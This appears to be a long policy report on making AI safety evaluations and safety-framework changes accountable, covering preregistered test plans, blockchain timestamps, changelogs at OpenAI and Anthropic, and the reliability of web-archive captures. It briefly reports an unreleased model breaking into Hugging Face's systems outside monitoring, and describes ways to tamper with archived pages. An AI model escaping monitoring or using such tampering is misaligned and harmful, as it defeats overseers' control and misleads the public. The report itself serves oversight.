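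Low rates of outcome switching can be misleading, because the registry entry may have changed before the final version. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (May 2026), the primary outcome differed between the final registry entry and the paper in only 8 of 45 trials. In *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (July 2025), 7% of 122 trials changed a primary outcome between the last registry entry and the paper, but 71% had already changed one between the first entry and the last.

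Journals catch little of this. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, examined 251 trial reports. Among the trials whose reports they could compare with the registry, 49% had inconsistent primary outcomes, and only 15% of those reports disclosed the inconsistency. They also followed 78 papers from preprint to journal and found no major improvement in most aspects of reporting after peer review. The gastroenterology study found that some journals that required registration had published unregistered trials.

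None of these studies was an experiment, so they can't show how much a determined journal could achieve. But they suggest that a public plan has limited value when nobody has the job of comparing it with the results. An AI developer should give that job to a named person outside the evaluation team and require the comparison before release.

### Timestamping trial plans on a blockchain

In 2014 Carlisle proposed a way to prove that a trial's plan existed before its results, without relying on a registry. Researchers would hash the plan, generate a bitcoin address from the hash, and send a tiny payment there. The blockchain would fix the date of the payment, and anyone with the same file could regenerate the address.

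*How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science* (2016), by two doctors, Irving and Holden, presented a test of this method without crediting Carlisle. After he complained, they posted a second version that credited him. According to Retraction Watch's *plagiarism concerns raised over popular blockchain paper on catching misconduct* (2016), the journal refused to retract the paper because its scientific content was "still valid". The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, discussed what appears to be the same case, and most of its forum favoured a correction.

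In *The most interesting case of scientific irreproducibility?* (2017), Himmelstein tried to reproduce Irving and Holden's timestamp and found that it had never existed. Irving and Holden had apparently pasted text from a formatted Word document into a website that hashes plain text, so another person could easily get a different hash. They had then entered the hash as the password of an online bitcoin wallet, which generated its address at random, so nothing derived from the plan reached the blockchain. A fourth peer reviewer came to the same conclusion, and on 8 June 2017 the journal published Irving and Holden (2017), *RETRACTION*, which withdrew all three versions of their paper at their request.

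The first two reviewers approved the paper without examining the cryptography. A developer can avoid a similar oversight by having someone outside the team verify each timestamp on the day it is made, using only the files an auditor would receive.

Himmelstein also points out that even when a timestamp is valid, the author may have stamped other versions too. A dishonest researcher could stamp ten plans, each with a different outcome, and later produce only the one that came true. Registries make this harder because ten public entries for one trial would look odd. A company that stamps its plans privately needs to number them in a log and let an outsider count them.

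Later designs tried to control the trial itself. In *Improving data transparency in clinical trials using blockchain smart contracts*, Nugent, Upton and Cimpoesu (2016) used programs on a blockchain to stop researchers from adding patients until they had deposited the plan and its outcomes. Tests with artificial data showed that this could work. The method enforces the order of steps well, but the claim that it "prevents all forms of manipulation" goes too far, because a researcher can still enter a false measurement.

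Wong, Bhattacharya and Butte (2019), in *Prototype of running clinical trials in an untrustworthy environment using blockchain*, replayed part of a completed trial of the drug omalizumab. They built a web portal on a private blockchain that a regulator would run, and recreated records for four of the trial's 159 patients. They then attacked the system by logging in as the trial's sponsor and replacing two patients' records with versions that listed no side effects. The portal kept the originals and saved the replacements as new versions, with the sponsor's name and the time. They also changed the list of treatments directly in storage, and the hash check identified the altered file.

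The system caught the changes in both tests, but the tests were simple attacks by its own designers. An ordinary hash chain would have caught the same changes if a regulator held the correct hashes, as this system requires. The prototype also did not test whether researchers had chosen their outcome in advance.

### Committing to an AI evaluation

Advance plans offer less protection in AI than in medicine. Researchers register a medical trial before its data exist, but evaluators can question a model as often as they like and write the plan after seeing its answers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released later.

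Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which almost certainly none were. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in about 73% of cases. In a registered follow-up, six of seven misleading combinations stopped producing false findings on the new model. Among models from a single company, misleading combinations stopped producing false findings less often, but still at least half the time. Successive builds of one model are presumably even more alike, so a developer that tunes its test on an early build can probably predict the result on the final one.

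Evaluators should write the test plan before any testing of the new model, including early builds. If they can't, the plan should disclose what they already know. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts can be good practice, but if evaluators report results from only one, readers need to know about the other 14.

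Here is a plan that Marram Labs could have entered on 1 April for its second set of questions:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 questions drawn at random from 900 that outside virologists wrote; hash of the questions and answers |
| Model | Build 2.0.4-h, the version without refusal training |
| Effort | At least the tools and time used in March, plus 40 hours of expert work on prompts, using separate practice questions |
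| Scoring | Automatic grader, with its version and prompt attached; a virologist checks every answer it marks wrong |
| Runs | Three full runs; the average counts |
| Invalid runs | Repeat a run if technical faults cut off more than ten answers, and report it anyway |
| Threshold | 60% on either the March set or the new set keeps the restriction |
| Earlier knowledge | March results; no one has run the model on the new questions |

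With this plan in the log, a score of 58% could not have justified lifting the restriction. The rule on invalid runs would also have covered the March run that lost 37 answers. The rule would apply equally to a run with an inconveniently high score.

Readers also need to be able to check how much effort went into the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to describe prompts, tools, computing limits and any attempts to get around safeguards. It also asks for the number of runs and the results under other test conditions, which makes it harder to publish only reassuring results.

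*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators testing for rare failures decide in advance what failure rate the test should be able to detect. If none of 300 independent attempts to obtain dangerous help succeeds, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 attempts with no successes.

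Evaluators should lock the test plan with a trusted timestamp before the first scored run. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts. Their software also checked after every request that the intended model had answered, and stopped if it hadn't. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for a verifiable plan before anyone builds the test.

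After testing, the system card should account for every planned run, including those that crashed or never took place. It should also state whether the company set its threshold before or after the test, as the STREAM disclosure standard requires. A report can apparently earn full marks on this point even if the company didn't set the threshold in advance, as long as the company says so. A high STREAM score therefore doesn't show that a company committed to anything beforehand.

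### When the test has to change

Developers can reasonably object that they don't know what a new model will do. If it solves the test in a way nobody expected, or shows a dangerous ability that the plan doesn't cover, a rigid plan would be worse than none.

A binding plan can still allow for later changes. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators change their interpretation when new facts emerge, provided they acknowledge the change. The physics researchers never edit a locked file, even when they find a flaw in it. A developer can likewise leave the original plan unedited and add a numbered, dated amendment that gives the reason for the change and states whether anyone had seen results when it was written.

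Amendments that make a test less likely to find danger should also be harder to make than those that make it more likely to. Medical registries mainly guard against false findings of benefit, but the worst mistake in a safety test is to miss a real danger. If an unplanned experiment shows that Marram 2 is more capable than the planned test suggested, the company should act on that result immediately. If an amendment would lower the score or raise the threshold, someone outside the evaluation team should approve it, and the company should report the result under both the old and new rules.

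If evaluators discover that the model found the answer key online, they have a good reason to discard those answers, which made the score misleadingly high. A reader who sees the evidence and the scores with and without those answers can agree. If the model scores 98% honestly, the evaluators will need a harder test for the next model, but this one has still reached the threshold. Companies sometimes want to replace a test at that point, and a dated plan makes the old result harder to ignore. The threshold in the published safety framework needs similar protection, since a company could change it shortly before a release.

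### Plans that would leak the test

Publishing the questions would ruin many tests, because the text could end up in the next model's training data and a high score would then reflect memory rather than ability. An attacker might also learn from a detailed plan which routes to a weapon the experts consider most promising.

Most of the plan is less sensitive than that. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. Analysis methods and study limitations can generally be public. Detailed test methods and full threat models go to trusted networks. Private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses stay private. By this standard, Marram Labs could probably publish its threshold, number of runs and rule for invalid runs, but not its questions.

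For the rest, the company can publish a hash of the full plan, with a random number added as in the log, and give the plan itself to an outside body such as a government AI safety institute. After the test, that body compares the plan with the results and publishes a short statement in the system card. The body should also state how many plans it received for the model, so that readers can tell whether the company submitted more than one version.

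Some tests would be safer if the developer never held the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. The developer could not then tune its model to the questions, but the outside body would need secure access to an unreleased model, which companies may be reluctant to give.

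## Publishing changes to a safety policy

A locked test plan settles how evaluators will test a model, but its thresholds usually come from the company's published safety framework, which the company can change. It often should, because companies wrote the first frameworks before any model was near the thresholds, and some of their guesses about risk and testing turned out to be wrong. Outsiders need to see what changed, when and why, preferably before the company relies on the new wording to release a model.

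### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must also explain how the company updates it. If the company makes a "material modification", a term the law does not define, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

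In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Measure 1.3 requires a company to give every update to its safety framework, however small, a version number and a changelog, a dated list of what changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the European AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it is inadequate. Each assessment must cover any times the company did not follow the framework, and why.

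New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen report that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reporting than California does, but is otherwise quite similar. Companies can therefore expect a comparable duty to publish changes.

A company that breaks the California rules, for instance by failing to publish a required document, can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, argues that this does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic. Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, and at that rate it would earn $1 million in under half an hour. Gallagher describes several apparent breaches of companies' own frameworks but no penalty for any of them, though regulators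 may be investigating in private. The European Commission was due to start enforcing its rules in August 2026. The state laws may not last, because the White House proposed in March 2026 that federal law override them.

Neither the section on frameworks in California's SB 53 nor the EU code's measures on them require a hash, a trusted timestamp or any other cryptographic proof. California's section also doesn't require the company to keep the old version online. A company could comply by overwriting the old file and posting a justification. Anyone who hadn't saved the earlier text would then have to trust the company's account of what changed. The EU arrangement is better because the AI Office receives each version and can keep a copy that the company cannot alter. But Measures 1.3 and 1.4 do not require the company to publish the changelog.

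The 30 days allowed for publication can also leave outsiders unaware of the rule a company is using. Suppose Marram Labs raises its virology threshold from 60% to 65% on 1 June, releases a model on 10 June that scored 62%, and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The law requires a summary of the risk assessment at release, but it doesn't clearly settle which version of the framework applies before the new one is published. For 20 days, outsiders would be judging the release against a threshold the company had already dropped. A company can avoid this by publishing each new version before applying it.

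### How three companies publish changes

Anthropic has the most useful system of the three. It numbers the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, keeps the older ones available, and maintains a public page that explains each update. For the May 2025 change, the page also offered a copy of the policy with the added and removed words marked. Even people who objected to that change praised the page.

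OpenAI puts a version number and date at the front of its Preparedness Framework and a change log at the back. The first version stayed online when the second came out in April 2025, so a commentary on the new text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, could link to both. However, OpenAI introduces the change log with "Key changes include", so it may not list every change.

OpenAI also dates later edits to at least some of its system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) lists a change dated 22 September. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests, so it added a note to the main text and put results from the new versions in an appendix. This is good practice because readers can tell which results came later.

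Google DeepMind also numbers the versions of its Frontier Safety Framework and has described the main changes in blog posts. Companies usually write such posts to present a new version as an improvement, so the posts are convenient for learning what was added but unreliable for finding what was removed.

A comparison copy solves this problem for small edits, because software generates it from the two texts and marks every change, including embarrassing ones. It is much less helpful after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line is marked as new. In that case, the company should publish a table that lists every commitment in the old version and states whether the new one keeps, changes or drops it.

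### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, which replaced one from December 2023, shows why such a table would help. OpenAI said that its models would soon need stronger safeguards, which take planning; that it needed automated tests because it was releasing models more often; and that it had learned from a year of experience. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

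The change log reports several reductions. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its operations. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a category for further research. It also removed persuasion, such as the use of a model for political manipulation, from the framework. OpenAI said persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its own usage rules. Readers who disagree with this decision can still find it and read the reason for it.

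The disputed change is about **fine-tuning**, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The 2023 version called for tests on models that OpenAI had fine-tuned for a specific kind of misuse, to see the worst case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required this and that OpenAI had left it out of its list of changes. Fortune quoted him as concluding that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that the company had updated the framework.

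The second version supports the first half of Adler's complaint. OpenAI now adapts its tests to the access attackers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do if it planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). There is a reasonable argument for this, since outsiders can't freely fine-tune a model that stays on OpenAI's computers. But weights can be stolen, and OpenAI does let customers fine-tune some models. In the change log, OpenAI says that the new version of this part of testing provides "more detail" and considers a range of techniques. Readers are unlikely to infer from this that a particular test has become optional.

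*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, especially in its attention to misaligned models that the company uses internally. But it also called the framework "totally inadequate", partly because the sections on safeguards rarely state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A change log could have shown what happened to the fine-tuning tests, though it would not have settled whether the framework was adequate.

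### Anthropic's security change of May 2025

Anthropic's policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. At the third level, ASL-3, the company must protect a model's weights against theft by a range of attackers, which at first included most of its own employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this standard to exclude theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

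Anthropic considered the change minor. It said that theft of the model was not a large part of the risk that amateurs would use it to build weapons, and that the risks from a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher didn't depend on theft.

Critics disagreed with both points. Criminals or rival developers may steal a valuable model for other reasons, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. A stolen model that automates research could help a less careful company catch up. Critics also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the relevant access. If most technical staff had it, the exception was large, and a hacker could get around the standard by taking over one of their accounts.

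Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the company reached that conclusion about Opus 4 before 14 May, the earlier, stricter standard applied for at least some days, and Anthropic may not have met it. If it reached the conclusion later, it did so in the last eight days before the release, which seems late for such an important decision. The timing could have an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep.

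The comparison copy made the edit easy to find, but readers couldn't use it to answer this question. That takes two internal records: the dated finding that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, and evidence of the security in place that day. If both were in a log that Anthropic had anchored outside the company, an auditor could answer the question quickly.

A company often understands a risk better as the critical moment approaches, and may honestly conclude that its earlier rule was too strict. Some people defended late changes in principle for this reason. But an outsider can't easily tell such a company from one lowering a standard it was about to miss, and a last-minute change leaves no time for anyone to object.

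### Anthropic's version 3.0 and its second framework

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher recounts the reasons two senior figures gave. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old version put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting they had them could force a very costly slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

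Karnofsky's argument matters to anyone who relies on safety records. If a company must stop its business when a model crosses a threshold, the people who write the finding have a strong reason to conclude that the model is below it. A rule that doesn't require the company to stop may produce more honest findings, but the public would then learn that a model is dangerous without a promise that the company will stop.

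Gallagher considers the change a failure that current laws can't address. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If the compliance document is the company's only legal framework, SB 53's duty to justify material modifications applies to that document alone, and Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without having to justify it under the law. Anthropic did publish its new policy, apparently by choice.

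OpenAI has made a similar division. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI promises to list material updates, with reasons, in a changelog within 30 days. That promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, and it is narrower than Measure 1.3, which requires a changelog entry for every update. The text of the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no version number or date.

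The two sets of rules also differ in substance. OpenAI removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it is one of the four risks in the legal document because the EU code requires companies to assess it. In that document, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no levels for it. Readers checking whether OpenAI still tracks this risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which document they read.

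A company with both a binding and a voluntary safety framework should state in each how it relates to the other and publish changes to both in one list. Otherwise, if the company moves a commitment from the binding framework to the voluntary one, one changelog will show only a removal and the other only an addition.

### OpenAI's revision since August 2026

OpenAI announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. It cited a break-in by one of its unreleased models into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the possibility that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening and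 not just a response to the break-in.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, criticised the company for not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin and Axios reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, even though OpenAI had reorganised its categories and thresholds in 2025. A published comparison of the two versions would let readers check how much of the old text had survived.

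In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also committed to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the company released the model later that month. In early December, version 2 still appeared to be the latest published version.

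OpenAI may have specified the Critical standard outside the framework, so this doesn't prove that it broke its own rule. The August announcement describes many new requirements, including stronger isolation of the computers that run Astra's training. If a monitoring alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers safeguards from training to deployment. But the August announcement does not identify its requirements as the Critical standard that version 2 calls for, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI considers that condition met.

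OpenAI's rules are now spread over a framework from April 2025 and several later posts, none of which is formally an amendment. Most of the new rules are stricter, which is less worrying than an undocumented weakening would be. Still, OpenAI could have issued a one-page version 2.1 in August that defined the Critical standard for cybersecurity, and left the full rewrite until later. Companies tend to wait for the complete revision because it makes a better announcement, but in the meantime they make decisions under rules that nobody outside the company can look up.

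### Which changes are material

SB 53 doesn't define "material", so companies have to decide for themselves which edits qualify. A sensible test is whether the edit could change what the company does with any model, or what outsiders learn about it. This covers edits to thresholds, even by one digit, and to test methods, safeguards, deadlines, approvers and reporting duties. It doesn't cover reorganising ten pages without changing any commitment.

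By this test, Anthropic's security change was material because it reduced the range of thieves that the company had to stop. OpenAI's change to fine-tuning tests was also material. Both companies could argue that the effect on risk was small, but that argument belongs in the justification and doesn't excuse a company from giving one.

Small edits can also add up. If Marram Labs raised its threshold by one percentage point every few months and called each change immaterial, the threshold could rise from 60% to 65% without the company ever justifying the increase. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one it justified, as well as with the previous version. A simpler option is to follow the EU code and list every edit, marking the material ones so that readers can find them easily.

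A company can also change its policy by reinterpreting the text without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Version 2 of its policy lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models at that level. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that can also act independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, including Adler, found the wording clear.

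OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework's description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. Whichever reading is right, the public learned of OpenAI's interpretation from the safety report on a model the company had already decided to release. A company should announce such an interpretation as it would announce an edit to the policy, and then correct the ambiguous wording.

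### Is an open weakening still accountable?

Anthropic weakened its commitments in version 3.0 of its safety policy, but people could read the old and new commitments and the company's reasons, and many criticised the change. This is much better than a silent edit. Some people see such openness as the main value of voluntary policies, because they show how a company currently weighs safety against its other aims, even if they don't bind it.

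But documentation alone can't make a company keep a promise. If a company can remove any rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, a perfect changelog will only record when that happened. Accountability also requires somebody who can object in time and impose consequences, such as a board that can refuse the change, a regulator or a large customer. Gallagher argues that companies shouldn't write their own standards at all. She draws a comparison with financial accounting, in which an independent board sets the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. That would prevent a company from weakening its own rules, though the independent board would need enough expertise to keep up with the technology.

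Some rules state the conditions under which they can be weakened. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions depend partly on OpenAI's own judgement, but they give critics specific requirements to check.

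A waiting period would help more. Stricter rules can apply at once, but a company should publish any weaker rule at least 30 days before using it, and judge models already in testing by the old rule. If the company can't wait, it can grant a waiver for one model and publish the reason. Granting a waiver is more honest than hurriedly editing the rule because it shows that the model did not meet the rule, though companies may dislike waivers for that reason.

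### What a change notice should contain

The notice below covers Anthropic's May 2025 change. Entries that begin with "To add" are details the company would have to supply. Critics asked for several of them at the time.

| Part of the notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document and versions | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2.1 to 2.2 |
| In force | 14 May 2025. To add: dates of approval and publication |
| Old rule | ASL-3 security must protect model weights against theft by most employees |
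| New rule | The standard no longer covers employees with access to systems that process model weights |
| Effect | Weaker; material |
| Reason | Theft adds little to the risk of amateurs building weapons, and the risks from automated AI research don't depend on it |
| Why now | To add: what prompted the change eight days before a release |
| Size of the exception | To add: the approximate share of employees with this access, and a definition of the systems |
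| Models affected | Claude Opus 4, released 22 May 2025. To add: the date on which Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed ASL-3 |
| Compliance with the old rule | To add: whether security met it until 14 May, and who checked |
| Approval | To add: who proposed and approved the change, when, and any objections |
| Related documents | To add: other policies that use the same definition, and whether they change too |
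| Proof | To add: links to both versions and a comparison copy, a hash of each version, and a trusted timestamp on the whole notice |

Some answers might help an attacker, such as the exact list of systems that hold the weights. The company can publish a range or a general description and put the details in its internal log under the same notice number. Most entries take a few minutes to fill in, but "Compliance with the old rule" takes longer because somebody has to check. Companies are most likely to leave that entry blank, so the approver should refuse to sign a notice without it.

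## Preserving published pages from outside the company

Even a well-designed change notice depends on the company that writes it, and some changes never get one. Many earlier policies survive in web archives as copies the company can't edit. A **capture** is a copy of a web page that an archive saved at a recorded time. A capture can be excellent evidence, but the page an archive displays isn't always the page that was online on the date shown.

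### How an archive makes and replays a capture

*Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (Aturban, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of web archive. General archives save whatever they find across the web, national archives cover one country's sites, and on-demand archives save pages that users submit. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the most popular archive, finds pages itself and also saves pages that users submit.

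A program called a **crawler** takes an address from a queue and requests the page, much as a browser would. The website's server returns a file of HTML, which normally contains the page's text and layout. The crawler stores the response, the time and technical details in an archive file, usually in the WARC format. It then adds any links it finds to the queue. Images, style sheets and scripts are separate files with their own addresses, so the crawler may not save them until hours or months later.

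The Wayback Machine includes the time of each capture in the capture's URL as 14 digits. For example, 20260624140000 means 14:00 UTC on 24 June 2026. The archive sets this time, so the company can't backdate it.

When someone opens the capture, the archive's software reassembles the page, adds a banner with the capture date, and rewrites the links so that the browser loads each part from the archive. If the archive has no copy of a part from that date and time, it supplies the nearest one, whether earlier or later. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) examines a weather forecast page captured in December 2004. The archived parts dated from almost two months before the page was captured to about eight years after, but the banner showed a single date.

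An archived page may show a logo saved on a different date, which does no harm, but its links may also open captures from other dates. If a reader opens a March capture of a policy page and clicks on the PDF, the archive may supply a PDF that it saved in June. The reader has to check the 14-digit timestamp in the URL again after every click.

The main text of an archived page can also come from the wrong date. Many websites first send a nearly empty page, then use a script to fetch the text, which an archive may save at a different time. Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, found almost 15,000 captures of CNN's home page that combined the page with content saved more than two days earlier or later. In a sample of 600 captures spanning about ten months, 45 displayed the same headline, from the time of the July 2016 Democratic convention.

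If an AI company built its policy page this way, a capture dated March could display a threshold written in June. To check, a reader can add "id_" after the 14 digits to open the **raw capture**, which is the stored response without the archive's changes. If the sentence about the threshold is in the raw HTML, the capture date applies to it. Otherwise, the reader has to find the file containing it and check when the archive saved that file. The Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" feature largely avoids the problem because it loads the page in a browser and saves the parts at nearly the same time.

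### Dating an edit from two captures

In an earlier example, the invented developer Marram Labs raised its virology threshold from 60% to 65% on 1 June and published the new framework on 30 June. Suppose an archive captured the old framework on 24 June and the new one on 4 July. The captures show only that the new framework went online at some point in those ten days.

California's 30-day deadline for publishing the change would have been 1 July, which falls between the two captures. The captures are consistent with the company's stated date, but also with 3 July, which would be too late. If another archive has a capture from the evening of 30 June with the new threshold, the company met the deadline. It therefore helps to search several archives. Memento aggregators list captures of the same address from many archives at once.

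The captures would be stronger evidence if Marram Labs said it had published the change on 1 June, because the 24 June capture still has the old text. The company could still be telling the truth, since a website can serve an outdated copy for a while after an edit, but that would rarely last three weeks.

Two matching captures don't prove that nothing changed between them. A company could weaken a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and restore the old wording on Wednesday, and weekly captures could miss the change.

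A server often reports when a file last changed, and archives may store this date with the capture. If the PDF saved on 4 July has a "last modified" date of 30 June, that supports the company's account. But the company's server supplies the date, and rebuilding a website can reset it, so it is much weaker evidence than a capture.

Archived captures can date changes to popular pages very closely. Weigle and colleagues dated a change in how CNN built its home page to within 76 minutes, because the Wayback Machine had captured the page just before and just after the change. Policy pages are usually less popular. *FP-Radar* (2021), a study of online tracking based on old captures, notes that the Wayback Machine visits less popular websites less often. Anyone who needs to date policy changes closely should request captures on a schedule, ideally every day when a major release is near.

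### What happens when an archive moves

A capture is useful as evidence only if people can still find it years later. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 captures in 17 archives from November 2017 to January 2019. During that time, four archives changed their addresses without automatically redirecting readers to each capture's new location, so the researchers had to work out the new addresses by hand.

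Those four archives held 1,981 of the captures, and the moves affected 537 of them. The researchers found 517 again, but with a different capture time, original address or status code (the server's report of whether a request succeeded). They couldn't find the other 20.

The count is strict enough to include a BBC page whose capture time moved by only ten minutes. Only about one capture in 800 disappeared completely, but a changed date can be worse than a missing page because the reader may not notice it. After the move, one link to a capture from February 2006 led to a capture from October 2006 with different content. Someone who had cited that link as proof of the February wording would have been pointing readers to the wrong text.

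A citation should give the archive's name, the link to the archived copy, the page's original address and the exact capture time. Anyone citing an important page should also keep a copy.

### When a replayed page differs from the original

The faults described so far are accidents, but people can also exploit the way archives reassemble pages. *Rewriting History*, a 2017 study by Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, identified three weaknesses in the Wayback Machine.

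| Weakness | How it works | Who can use it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive escape | During replay, the page loads a file from the live web instead of the archive | Whoever owns the live address today | The archive instructs browsers to load files only from approved addresses |
| Same-origin escape | Browsers normally stop embedded content from another site from changing the page, but the archive serves both from one address | Whoever supplied the embedded content before the capture | Readers check the text in the raw capture |
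| Anachronism injection | The archive never saved one part of the page, so someone publishes a new version of that part and has the archive save it | Whoever owns the missing part's address | Readers check when the archive saved each part |

The researchers demonstrated an attack on a 2011 capture of the Reuters website that loaded a file from a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain and, without breaking into the archive, replaced a headline and images for everyone who opened the capture, then switched the attack off. Most of their attacks leave the stored data untouched, so an expert can often recover the original text. In response, the Wayback Machine restricted where browsers may load files from and began showing readers when each part of a page was captured.

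In most of these cases, the attacker had to control a particular domain. A company can more easily change captures of its own policy page, because it controls the whole page before the archive saves it. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, using their own websites and eight archives. They put a script in the page that later fetched new instructions from their live server or from a newer capture. In seven of the archives, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, this let them change what readers saw long after the capture.

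The exception was Archive.today, which removes scripts and keeps only the finished page. But nobody knows who operates it, a serious drawback for an archive meant to provide trustworthy evidence.

A website can also send the archive's crawler a different page from the one it shows other visitors. All the Wayback Machine's crawlers in the study came from the Internet Archive's own network, so a server could easily recognise them and send them a page with the strict old threshold while showing everyone else the new threshold. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this leaves no trace in the stored page, whereas a script that alters a capture leaves its code there for an expert to find.

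Perma.cc has since fixed some of the flaws, and the Internet Archive and Archive.today discussed defences with the researchers. For now, the best protection against a dishonest publisher is to compare an archive's capture with a copy that an ordinary visitor saved at about the same time. A company would take a large risk by planting such a script in a policy page, because being caught would look far worse than most policy changes.

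### Why the hash of a replayed page changes

An archive's operator, or someone who breaks into the archive, could alter the stored captures. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017), a post on a university research group's blog, illustrates this with a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels. A private archive captured the page in July 2017 and displayed altered content in October.

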